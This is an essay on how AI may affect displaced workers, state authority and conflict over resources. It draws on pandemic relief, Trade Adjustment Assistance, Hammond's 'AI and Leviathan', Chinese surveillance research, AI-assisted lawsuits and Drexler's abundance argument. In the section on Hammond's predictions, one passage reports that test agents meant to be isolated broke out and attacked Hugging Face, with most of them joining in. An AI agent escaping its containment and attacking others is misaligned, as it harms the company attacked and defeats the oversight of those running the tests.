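A rich democracy can act fast, as the United States did in the pandemic. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March, and by mid-April the government was depositing up to $1,200 per adult into bank accounts. By early June, it had sent about 159 million payments worth $267 billion. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) reports that 76% of workers eligible for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned at work.

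When government support is counted, US poverty fell in 2020 despite the worst surge in unemployment since the 1930s. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate, which accounts for taxes and most government support, fell by 2.6 percentage points to 9.1%. Direct payments alone kept 11.7 million people out of poverty. The official poverty rate, which excludes those payments, rose from 10.5% to 11.4%.

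How quickly people were paid depended on the administrative systems available. The tax agency already had bank details for millions of people, while state unemployment offices had to check each claim, often on decades-old computer systems. By June, only about half of new claimants were getting their first payment within three weeks. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wage. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion.

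The support didn't last. *Monthly Poverty Rates in the United States during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Parolin et al., 2020) estimated that the new benefits kept about 18 million people out of poverty in April but only about 4 million in August and September, after the $600 supplement had ended. Congress later approved more payments, then let those end too. That was tolerable because most people could return to work. If job losses were permanent, ending support could do real harm, given the link between budget cuts and unrest in Europe.

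The pandemic also made generous support unusually easy. Almost everyone was at risk, the unemployed were clearly not to blame for losing their jobs, and the government could borrow at close to zero interest. A sudden wave of layoffs across many occupations might produce a similar response, but a slow decline in junior hiring probably would not.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Help for American workers who lost jobs to imports was much less impressive. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to win backing for lower tariffs, promising displaced workers retraining and income support. Workers had to petition the Department of Labor and show that trade had contributed to their layoff. The government did not approve any group of workers in the program's first seven years.

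Trade Adjustment Assistance grew later but stayed small compared with the damage. *The China Syndrome* estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered households' wage and salary income by about $549 per working-age adult. Total government payments rose by only about $58 per person, and the programme accounted for 23 cents of that. Medical, retirement and disability benefits accounted for far more, so many people got help by leaving the workforce rather than by finding new work.

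Studies disagree about whether the retraining worked. An official evaluation, which Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet summarised in 2012, found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers even four years later, partly because they had spent time in training. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a stronger comparison, based on the fact that some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so luck partly decided who got help. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the advantage faded with time. The programme may have worked quite well for the people it reached while failing most of those who needed it. Congress let it stop accepting new workers in July 2022.

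An AI version would have the same problem with proof, because employers' accounts of which layoffs AI caused are unreliable. Graduates who can't get hired would also have no layoff to cite in a petition. The 2020 payments reached many more people because most recipients had to prove only their identity and earnings.

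## Whether governments lose authority or gain it

To support displaced workers, a government needs money, offices that can process claims, and courts whose decisions people accept. Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects AI to overwhelm both the offices and the courts. Others expect AI to make governments so good at watching and managing people that nobody can resist them.

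### Hammond's argument

*AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond's series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their walls and underwear with lead, or create an authority strict enough to police the glasses. Hammond thinks AI resembles the glasses because it extracts information that used to be out of reach. For example, it can work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. The strict authority would be an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. If governments fail to adapt, Hammond expects people to retreat behind private walls instead.

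Hammond bases this on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. Finding a contractor, agreeing on terms and checking the work all cost money, so a company often saves by doing the work itself. Hammond argues that governments exist for similar reasons. People could in principle negotiate with every polluter upwind of them, but it's much cheaper to let the state tax pollution.

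In an invented example, a public patrol costs each household in a town $200 a year in tax. A private firm would charge $150, but choosing the firm, getting the neighbours to agree and checking its work would cost another $100, so the public patrol is $50 cheaper. If AI cuts those extra costs to $20, the private patrol becomes $30 cheaper. Neighbours who refused to pay would still benefit from the patrol, which is one reason to expect gates and private cameras as well.

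Governments could use the same tools, so the argument depends on private groups adopting them faster. In the second essay of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond points out that constitutional rights limit the state more than companies. The American government can't make a suspect take a lie-detector test that might incriminate him. The law also bars employers from forcing workers to take one, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce that ban once software can detect lies from a secret recording of someone's face. Slow procurement, court challenges and public-sector unions would delay the government further.

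The third essay of *AI and Leviathan* describes what might happen if the American government barely changed. In this scenario, regulators lose track of an economy that AI has sped up. AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. People turn to private arbitration, schools and security, and the federal government does little more than manage contracts. By the 2040s, some countries have collapsed and stronger ones have absorbed them, while the United States survives as a patchwork of small jurisdictions. Hammond calls this informed speculation and thinks reform could prevent it.

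The weakest part of the argument is the claim that relying on private companies weakens the state. A government that buys rockets from SpaceX can still decide what to launch. It loses capacity only if it can no longer make contractors do what it wants or replace those that refuse.

Easier monitoring has also strengthened states before. Hammond himself cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph spread, politicians could keep watch on distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond expects civil rights and slow adoption to hold governments back this time, which is a reasonable guess about the United States but a poor one about China.

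### His predictions for 2024 to 2027

Hammond gave dates for his predictions, so we can check the early ones. He expected AI to produce the vast majority of online content within a few years. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new web articles, and that the share had stopped rising in 2024. He was right that newspapers and film studios would fight back. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. But other publishers, including News Corp, licensed their work to AI companies.

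He also predicted a wave of downsizing like that of the late 1990s. So far, employers have blamed AI for only a small fraction of layoffs.

Hammond's most alarming prediction for these years was that AI agents would leak onto the internet and spread malware, much as the Morris worm spread in 1988. The closest event came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so Hammond was right to worry about leaks, but they attacked a company rather than infecting computers everywhere as a worm would.

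Hammond also expected a global rush to nationalise computing power, but governments have mostly invested in it instead. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. Private companies still own most of the biggest data centres.

With a year to go, Hammond has been right about the direction of several changes and too pessimistic about jobs. His record so far is weak evidence about whether governments will fail, because most of his predictions for these years concern technology, business and the media. He did not expect agencies and courts to become overloaded until between 2032 and 2035.

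### The printing press

Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In his account, cheap print let religious and political dissenters find one another and organise, which helped bring about the English Civil War. Decades of war across Europe then ended with rulers consolidating their lands into nation-states.

There is good evidence that printing helped dissent spread. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have chosen cities already open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to predict which cities would have a press.

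The English Civil War is a weaker example, because most of the growth in printing came after royal authority had begun to collapse. Charles I had already tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland and run out of money for the war that followed. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced censorship, in July 1641. Printers published about 850 titles in 1640 and about 4,000 in 1642, the year the war began. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but Parliament brought licensing back that year. Pamphlets probably widened the conflict and made it harder to settle.

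Historians usually credit war more than print for the rise of the nation-state. The best-known case is Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which argues that rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to pay for armies. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), by Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, argues that gunpowder weapons made war so expensive that divided states dropped out of the competition. Printing could also serve rulers directly. William Tyndale's *The Obedience of a Christian Man* argued that kings, not popes, had authority over their realms. Henry VIII received a copy a few years before he broke with Rome, according to The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment*.

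The English state came out of the civil war better able to tax and govern, even though the king was executed, so the war did not weaken the state in the sense used here. Parliament introduced a tax on goods such as beer in 1643 to pay for its army, and the monarchy kept the tax after it returned in 1660. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) describes how Britain became one of the most heavily taxed countries in Europe over the following century.

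The precedent therefore supports the fear that a new information technology can help a conflict to spread, and gives some hope that order can return. But it is a poor guide to timing, because almost two centuries separated Gutenberg's press from the civil war, while Hammond expects comparable changes within about twenty years.

### Taxis and ride-sharing

Hammond's more recent precedent is the taxi business. Cities used to license drivers and set fares. Uber and Lyft then used phones to match drivers with passengers, and customer ratings to police drivers' behavior. The apps did reduce waste. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger, in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016), found that in most of the American cities they studied, Uber drivers had a passenger in the car for a larger share of their working time than taxi drivers did.

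Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to private companies. According to city records, taxis' share was closer to a quarter in 2019, before the pandemic, which is still a steep drop.

The claim that government lost control is wrong for New York. The Taxi and Limousine Commission licensed the app companies' drivers too, and required the companies to hand over trip records. In 2018 the city limited the number of cars, and the commission set minimum pay for drivers. The commission ended up with more vehicles to regulate and much better data about them.

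Other cities fit Hammond's argument better. Ruth Collier, Veena Dubal and Christopher Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), found that Uber commonly ignored existing rules and then obtained separate rules that suited it. State legislatures often passed these over the objections of cities, so some of the authority that cities lost went to the states.

Ride-sharing shows that a public licensing scheme can lose most of its market within a few years, even when officials and taxi drivers resist. It is much weaker evidence that whole states could lose authority the same way. Taxpayers can't switch to a different tax office as passengers switched to an app, and Uber still depends on public roads and on courts that enforce its contracts.

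### The narrow corridor

Hammond later co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which describes the dangers of states that are too weak or too strong. It uses a framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which people are free only when the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The framework calls a state that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan" and one that is too weak an "absent Leviathan", which leaves people at the mercy of whoever has local power. Staying in the corridor between them takes constant adjustment, because officials and citizens both try to gain power.

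Bullock and colleagues argue that very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to combine records and camera feeds and track what everyone does. But people could also use AI to create false identities or hide income in complicated financial structures, and billions of AI agents might generate too much activity for officials to follow. The outcome depends largely on who adopts the technology faster, since a lead for private groups makes the state less able to govern, while a lead for the state makes people less able to resist.

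Better enforcement can threaten freedom even when the laws don't change. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Police officers usually ignore this, but software makes every violation visible. If a government enforced all its existing rules this way, it would be much harsher than legislators intended, because they expected officials to use discretion.

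Automating the bureaucracy could also concentrate power, because it removes officials who might refuse an order. Bullock and colleagues therefore want people to keep supervising important decisions, and want privacy technology to limit what the state can see.

The framework describes the dangers well, but it doesn't show which one a country will face. It also makes the two failures look like opposites, although a country can suffer from both, with a despotic state in some places and almost no state in others. Since their coup in 2021, Myanmar's military rulers have installed facial-recognition cameras in several cities while losing much of the countryside to armed groups.

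### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Watching a whole population used to take a large staff. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time, one for every 180 residents, in addition to its informers. Software can do much of this work more cheaply, and there is evidence that it helps governments prevent unrest.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police and other security agencies in China bought more facial recognition after local unrest. The study matched 9,267 reports of local protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

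Police might have been planning these purchases anyway, so the researchers also used the weather to test whether unrest led to them. On days when unrest occurs somewhere in China, thunder or rain can affect whether people in a particular place join in. Purchases rose even more after unrest that the weather helped to explain, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It's harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in places that already had more facial recognition. Let A be the amount that local security agencies had bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. When the weather became more favourable to unrest by one standard deviation, unrest rose by about

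0.92 − 0.23A

standard deviations. In a place with an average amount of facial recognition, the rise was 0.92. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced it to 0.69, a cut of about a quarter. Two standard deviations more would cut it by about half. The effect was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software did not reduce unrest.

A well-run local government might buy more technology and also have fewer protests for other reasons. To check this, the researchers looked at AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. Police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

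This is fairly strong evidence that the technology helps police prevent unrest. However, although nobody controlled the weather, local governments chose how much AI to buy. The result is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the calculation. About three quarters of the recorded events were demands or threats rather than protests, although protests alone show a similar pattern. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

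The purchases also helped the AI industry. Firms that won security contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software products within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that fears unrest can therefore help pay for technology that other governments then buy.

These findings give less reason to expect that unrest would weaken states. If AI caused mass job losses and riots followed, a government with good surveillance might contain the riots without much money or many police. People would still have lost their livelihoods, and they would have less chance of forcing the government to help them.

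### AI-written lawsuits

American courts already show some of the strain that Hammond expected in the 2030s. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases involving people without lawyers held steady at about 11% for about two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise using about 2.8 million filings.

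Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to it at about the same time. But they found the rise in cases where a chatbot could help most easily, those that mainly require telling a clear story, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes. There was almost no rise in patent or securities cases. They also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 written before the technology was widely available, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026.

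If lawyers kept filing the same number of cases, a rise in the share of cases without lawyers from 11% to 16.8% would mean 63% more of those cases but only 7% more cases overall. The extra work seems to come as much from activity within each case as from the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of cases without lawyers were 158% above the pre-AI average. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it seldom does. Some filings also waste time by citing false or misstated precedents. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counted more than a dozen suits against employers in which judges had recently warned or punished people for doing this.

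Companies bear some of the cost too. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year. If AI led to mass layoffs, more of those laid off would be able to sue. That would add further to the courts' workload, but it might also give angry people an alternative to violence.

The extra cases filed without lawyers are not obviously worse than the old ones. Judges dismissed about 60% of such cases before AI and 63% since, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). People without lawyers still win fewer than 1% of their cases, but if there are 63% more cases and a slightly larger share settle, the number of settlements has nearly doubled. One man who speaks English as a second language and sued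 with AI's help called it a "game changer" in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The courts have become more useful to people like him, which should strengthen the state's authority.

Courts can also use AI to manage their caseloads, and it is well suited to repetitive lawsuits. When thousands of German car owners sued over diesel emissions, the higher regional court in Stuttgart tested software that sorted the nearly identical cases and found the relevant passages for judges. IBM, which developed the software and has an interest in promoting it, says it cut the time spent on each case by more than half.

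Agencies have dealt with large volumes of automated text before. New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million public comments on American internet rules in 2017 were fake. The Federal Communications Commission still went ahead with its decision. Fake comments on this scale can make it easier for officials to ignore what real people say, though they may not stop an agency from acting.

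### AI in public administration

Governments have had some clear successes with AI, mostly in finding money. In a trial that ended in 2022, the French tax authority used software to search aerial photographs of nine departments for undeclared swimming pools. It found more than 20,000 and collected about €10 million. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Neither agency had to reorganise much, because the software found cases that officials already had the power to pursue.

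The gains are less certain in ordinary office work. When the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant in late 2024, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Businesses have had similar results, so these findings don't show that governments are falling behind them.

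Finding a problem also helps only if someone acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which software identified fake firms set up for tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for such cases. The trial is good evidence for Hammond's claim that old procedures can stop a government from benefiting from new technology.

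A government can lose authority when its automated systems make mistakes. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to select people for checks, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch state still collected taxes and paid benefits, but many families now feared it. A government that rushed to automate support for displaced workers could make the same mistake with far more people.

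The American tax service shows how much politics matters. It audited 0.9% of individual returns for 2010 but 0.25% of those for 2019, after Congress repeatedly cut its budget. In the few months to May 2025, it lost about a quarter of its staff under the Trump administration. Its automated system picks out poor families who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. If the service lacks that technology or the staff to act on its findings, Hammond's prediction of collapsing audits could come true in the United States even as tax offices elsewhere become more effective.

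## Whether AI-driven growth makes people fight over resources

A government can keep order more easily when people have little to gain by fighting. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018), who co-wrote the 1991 story about a race for molecular manufacturing, argues that AI could help by making almost everything plentiful. If automation were about to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, a fair share would make everyone so much richer that trying to take most of the total would not be worth the risk. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

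### Why grabbing might stop paying

Drexler's argument uses *logarithmic utility*, a measure of how much people value resources in which every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose two parties each start with half of everything, the total then grows by a factor g, and one party ends up with a share q. That party's gain is

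ln(g × q / 0.5)

| | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an equal share | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Gain from a 90% share | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Gain from the remaining 10% | −1.20 | 5.30 |

If total wealth grows 1.5-fold while one party's share falls from half to 10%, that party loses 70% of what it had and has strong reason to resist. The same drop in share would leave it 200 times richer if total wealth grew 1,000-fold.

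Now suppose an attempt to take 90% can fail, and that failure puts the grabber back where it started, with a gain of zero. If p is the chance of failure, grabbing beats sharing when

(1 − p) × (gain from a 90% share) > gain from an equal share

Seizing resources is worth the risk if the chance of failure is below 59% with 1.5-fold growth, but only if it is below 8% with 1,000-fold growth. Few wars or coups have a chance of failure that low.

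Yet the extra gain from a successful grab is 0.59 in both cases. Under logarithmic utility, growth doesn't make a bigger share any less attractive. It only makes failure worse, because the failed grabber misses out on the growth. If a failed grabber still ended up with 10% of the enlarged total, grabbing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was below 27%, however much the total grew. The argument is therefore strongest where a fight would destroy the new wealth or shut the loser out of it, and it weakens the more a loser could expect to keep.

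A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges in a note that logarithmic utility gives the two doublings equal value. Drexler replies that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. This seems right for personal comforts, and the result depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose value. If people valued every extra dollar equally, grabbing resources would still be worthwhile at up to a 44% chance of failure after 1,000-fold growth. If extra resources lost value faster than the logarithm implies, with utility proportional to −1 divided by resources (another common assumption), the threshold would fall to about 0.04%.

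In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel on why prosperity has two opposing effects. It makes a neighbour a more tempting target, but it also makes the attacker need the loot less. Under logarithmic utility these effects cancel exactly, so the extra gain from fighting stays at 0.59 as both sides grow richer. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi adds that this is true of present human psychology, and that future decision-makers might have different appetites.

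### Growth that comes in steps

Drexler acknowledges that his calculation requires people to treat the whole expansion as a single decision. But growing 1,000-fold is the same as growing 1.5-fold about 17 times in a row, and a leader who looked only one step ahead would face the 59% threshold each time.

Even very fast growth may seem gradual to the people living through it. In Korinek and Suh's baseline simulation, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, several times faster than any large economy grows today. At that rate, it takes about 42 years to grow 1,000-fold. A politician who planned five years ahead would see it grow only about 2.3-fold, and grabbing resources would be worthwhile if the chance of failure were below 42%. So abundance may arrive too slowly to discourage a fight in the first years.

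People also have to believe in the abundance before it comes. In the talk, Drexler complained that there was no overlap between the technologies serious people found credible and those that physics allows. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to work out agreements in advance, so that governments would have a plan ready once events discredited their old assumptions. He thought quarrels over the resources of the South China Sea would then look absurd. His proposal is sensible, but it implies that abundance brings peace only if people prepare for it. A displaced worker who can't pay the rent has little reason to wait for promised riches.

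Drexler also concedes that some people want to rank above others, and growth can't give everyone a higher rank. He thinks growth would soften this problem, since the rich could stay ahead while everyone lived well. In his example, billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem and links it to security. Even a country with no use for more goods may want a larger share because it fears what a stronger neighbour would do. Drexler believes defensive technology could make unequal countries safe from one another, but he doesn't work this out in the essay. He also accepts that quarrels over religion, ethnicity or past wrongs could outlast the scarcity that first fed them.

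The example with two equal parties also leaves out people who own nothing but their ability to work. If AI made that ability worthless, they would start with no share and have no obvious way to claim one. Growth would make it possible to include them with a very small share of output. After a 1,000-fold expansion, 0.1% of output would equal everything the world produced before. Whether anyone would give them that share is a political question. The abundance argument depends on a reasonable division but includes no account of who would enforce it.

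### When land gets dearer and wages fall

Output can also grow while people become poorer, if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz analysed this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). When machines can replace workers, building more machines affects wages in the same way as adding workers. Each worker or machine then has less land to work with, so wages fall and rents rise.

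An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Let T be the amount of land and N the total amount of work, whether people or machines do it, and let output be

Y = T^0.2 × N^0.8

At first people do all the work. They earn 80 out of a national income of 100, and landowners earn 20. Machines that can do the same work then raise N tenfold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 631 |
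| Landowners' income | 20 | 126 |
| People's wages | 80 | 50 |
| Machine owners' income | 0 | 454 |

The country is more than six times richer, but wages have fallen by 37%. Workers who rent a home do even worse, because a day's pay now buys a tenth as much land. People would feel the loss most in housing and food, because both need land.

In the same example, a 28% tax on landowners' extra income would fully make up for the lost wages. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxes of this kind because taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. A fixed factor can therefore cause hardship in a growing economy, but it also produces income that is unusually easy to tax. The danger is greatest where landowners control the government or foreigners own the land.

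The result also depends on machines being close substitutes for people and on land remaining essential. If people kept an advantage in some kinds of work, more machines could raise their wages. If new technology let farmers grow more food or builders fit more homes on each acre, land would matter less. This is why farmland has become a much smaller part of rich countries' economies over the past two centuries, although land in successful cities has become very expensive.

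### Electricity, memory chips and building land

Electricity is the clearest example of AI competing with households for a resource. A May 2026 leader in The Economist, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres will account for 8.5% of American peak power demand in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025. If all other demand stayed the same, this would raise total peak demand by almost 5% in two years. American electricity use had barely grown for more than a decade before the AI boom.

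PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 eastern American states, holds auctions to set what power plants are paid for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after, when it reached a cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributed almost two thirds of the cost of the $270 auction to data centres. American household electricity prices rose by almost 7% in the year to December 2025, while consumer prices overall rose by 2.7%.

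Data centres were only one cause of those bills. Utilities were also replacing old lines, repairing storm damage and paying more for natural gas. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. New demand can therefore lower bills when there is spare capacity and raise them when there isn't. PJM expected the $329 price to add 1% to 5% to some customers' bills. Increases of that size have helped to provoke protests against data centres, but they are far too small to take away anyone's livelihood.

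Memory chips show how quickly a shortage can spread to ordinary buyers. AI servers use large amounts of fast memory, and the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips shifted production towards it. In December 2025 one of them, Micron, announced it would stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for standard computer memory would rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. The shortage has made phones and laptops more expensive. But makers have often responded to high prices by building too many factories, and memory prices collapsed as recently as 2022 and 2023.

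Building land is scarce only in certain places. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre, mainly for access to fibre-optic cables and the power grid. Data centres occupy a tiny part of the country, so they can push farmers or home builders out of a county without making land scarce in general.

Supply can expand a great deal in all three cases, though at different speeds. A solar farm can be built in a year or two once it has permission to connect to the grid, but getting permission can take longer than construction. A memory factory takes several years to build, and buyers of large gas turbines also wait several years. In the longer run, the physical limits are a long way off. Solar farms producing as much electricity as the United States now uses would cover roughly 10 million acres, about half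 a per cent of the land in the lower 48 states, though they would also need storage for the night. Drexler argued similarly in his talk that resources need not hold back growth in the near term.

So the shortages of 2026 look more like temporary bottlenecks than permanent limits on supply. In a slow transition, high prices would bring new supply before they did much harm, but in a rapid one, people could face several years of expensive power and housing while their wages are low.

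### Malthusian futures

Some writers expect scarcity to return even after a period of great abundance. Their reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until most people can barely feed themselves. Industrial growth has outpaced population for two centuries, but Robin Hanson suggested in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) that our era may be a brief exception. In Assadi's account of the argument, if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence.

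A human population growing 1% a year would take almost 700 years to use up a 1,000-fold expansion, but software could do it much sooner. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined computer emulations of human brains that firms could copy whenever another worker would earn more than it cost to run. Firms would keep making copies until wages fell to roughly that cost. If the number of copies doubled every month, it would grow 1,000-fold in ten months. Nick Bostrom described a similar economy in *Superintelligence* (2014). In these scenarios, owners of shares or land could become extremely rich, but people who relied on wages could not earn enough to eat.

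Bostrom also considered a darker possibility, in which competition favours digital minds that have lost the capacity for conscious experience because that capacity doesn't help them work. In another scenario, which Assadi attributes to Hanson, settlers spreading through space gradually give way to rivals that put all their resources into further expansion. Both scenarios are about who would survive centuries of competition, and have little bearing on whether laid-off workers would riot in the 2030s.

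When farming arose, higher output led to more fighting over land. Farmers could feed more people per acre than hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were often less healthy. As their numbers grew, they needed more land, and they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for it. On this account, population growth soon used up the extra food. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if the number of claimants grows more slowly than the resources.

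Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out competition leading to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, but he considers the specific scenarios very speculative. He also accepts that trends away from subsistence have lasted for centuries and may not reverse soon. Governments could limit the copying of digital minds or refuse to let them own property, although a country that did so might fall behind others. For a transition lasting years or decades, the relevant part of the Malthusian argument is the fall in wages, which cheap machine labour would be enough to cause.

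### Less to lose and more to take

Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó built a model that explains why growth can either reduce social conflict or increase it. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (2008), a draft of an article published in 2011, adds a third occupation to a standard model of trade. People can work in a labour-intensive industry, work in a capital-intensive one, or take what others produce. This third occupation, *appropriation*, includes everyone from car thieves to guerrillas who tax a territory.

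People switch between work and appropriation until both pay the same. Let w be the wage, r the return on a unit of capital, K the amount of capital, L the number of workers, L_A the number who live by appropriation, and A the fraction of output they take. The condition for equal pay simplifies to

A / L_A = w / (rK + wL)

As more people turn to appropriation, they get in one another's way, so the left side falls. The right side is one worker's wage as a fraction of what the economy would pay out if everyone did productive work. More people turn to appropriation when that fraction shrinks, either because wages fall and people have less to lose, or because income from capital rises and there is more to take.

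Multiplying both sides by L shows that the fraction of output taken, divided by the fraction of people taking it, equals the labour share the economy would have if everyone worked. In an invented example, the fraction taken is 0.12 times the square root of the fraction of people taking it. With a labour share of 60%, 4% of people live by appropriation and take 2.4% of output. If the labour share halves to 30%, the share of people doing so rises to 16% and they take 4.8%. The increase is fourfold because of the square root, but the share of people would rise for any curve on which returns fall as more people join.

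If wages and returns to capital both grew 1,000-fold, nothing on the right side would change, and just as many people would live by appropriation. The model contradicts Drexler's conclusion because it assumes that people compare money incomes and never become satisfied. If people do lose interest in extra wealth, growth should help more than the model predicts. But AI could raise returns to capital much faster than wages, a danger that appears in the model and is missing from Drexler's example with two equal parties. In the worst case, appropriation increases so much that growth makes everyone worse off, including owners.

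In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, giving everyone the same cash payment does not reduce appropriation, because people who receive it still face the same choice between working and taking. Subsidising wages with a tax on capital does reduce it, because work then pays better. India's rural work guarantee fits this reasoning, since people had to work to receive the money. A universal payment might still help in reality if people with a secure income are less desperate or fear losing the payment by going to prison, but the model includes neither effect. If AI left little useful work to subsidise, governments would have to rely on cash or invent jobs.

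### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war offered a good test because the country exports both coffee, which needs many workers, and oil, which needs few. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and compared places that produced more of a commodity with those that produced less as world prices changed. The comparison is convincing because fighting in one Colombian municipality is unlikely to move the world price of oil.

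Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Compared with places that grew no coffee, the average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups and 14% more deaths from the war. Wages and working hours also fell more where farmers grew more coffee. But when the price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14% in oil-producing municipalities. Local governments there had more revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and local leaders.

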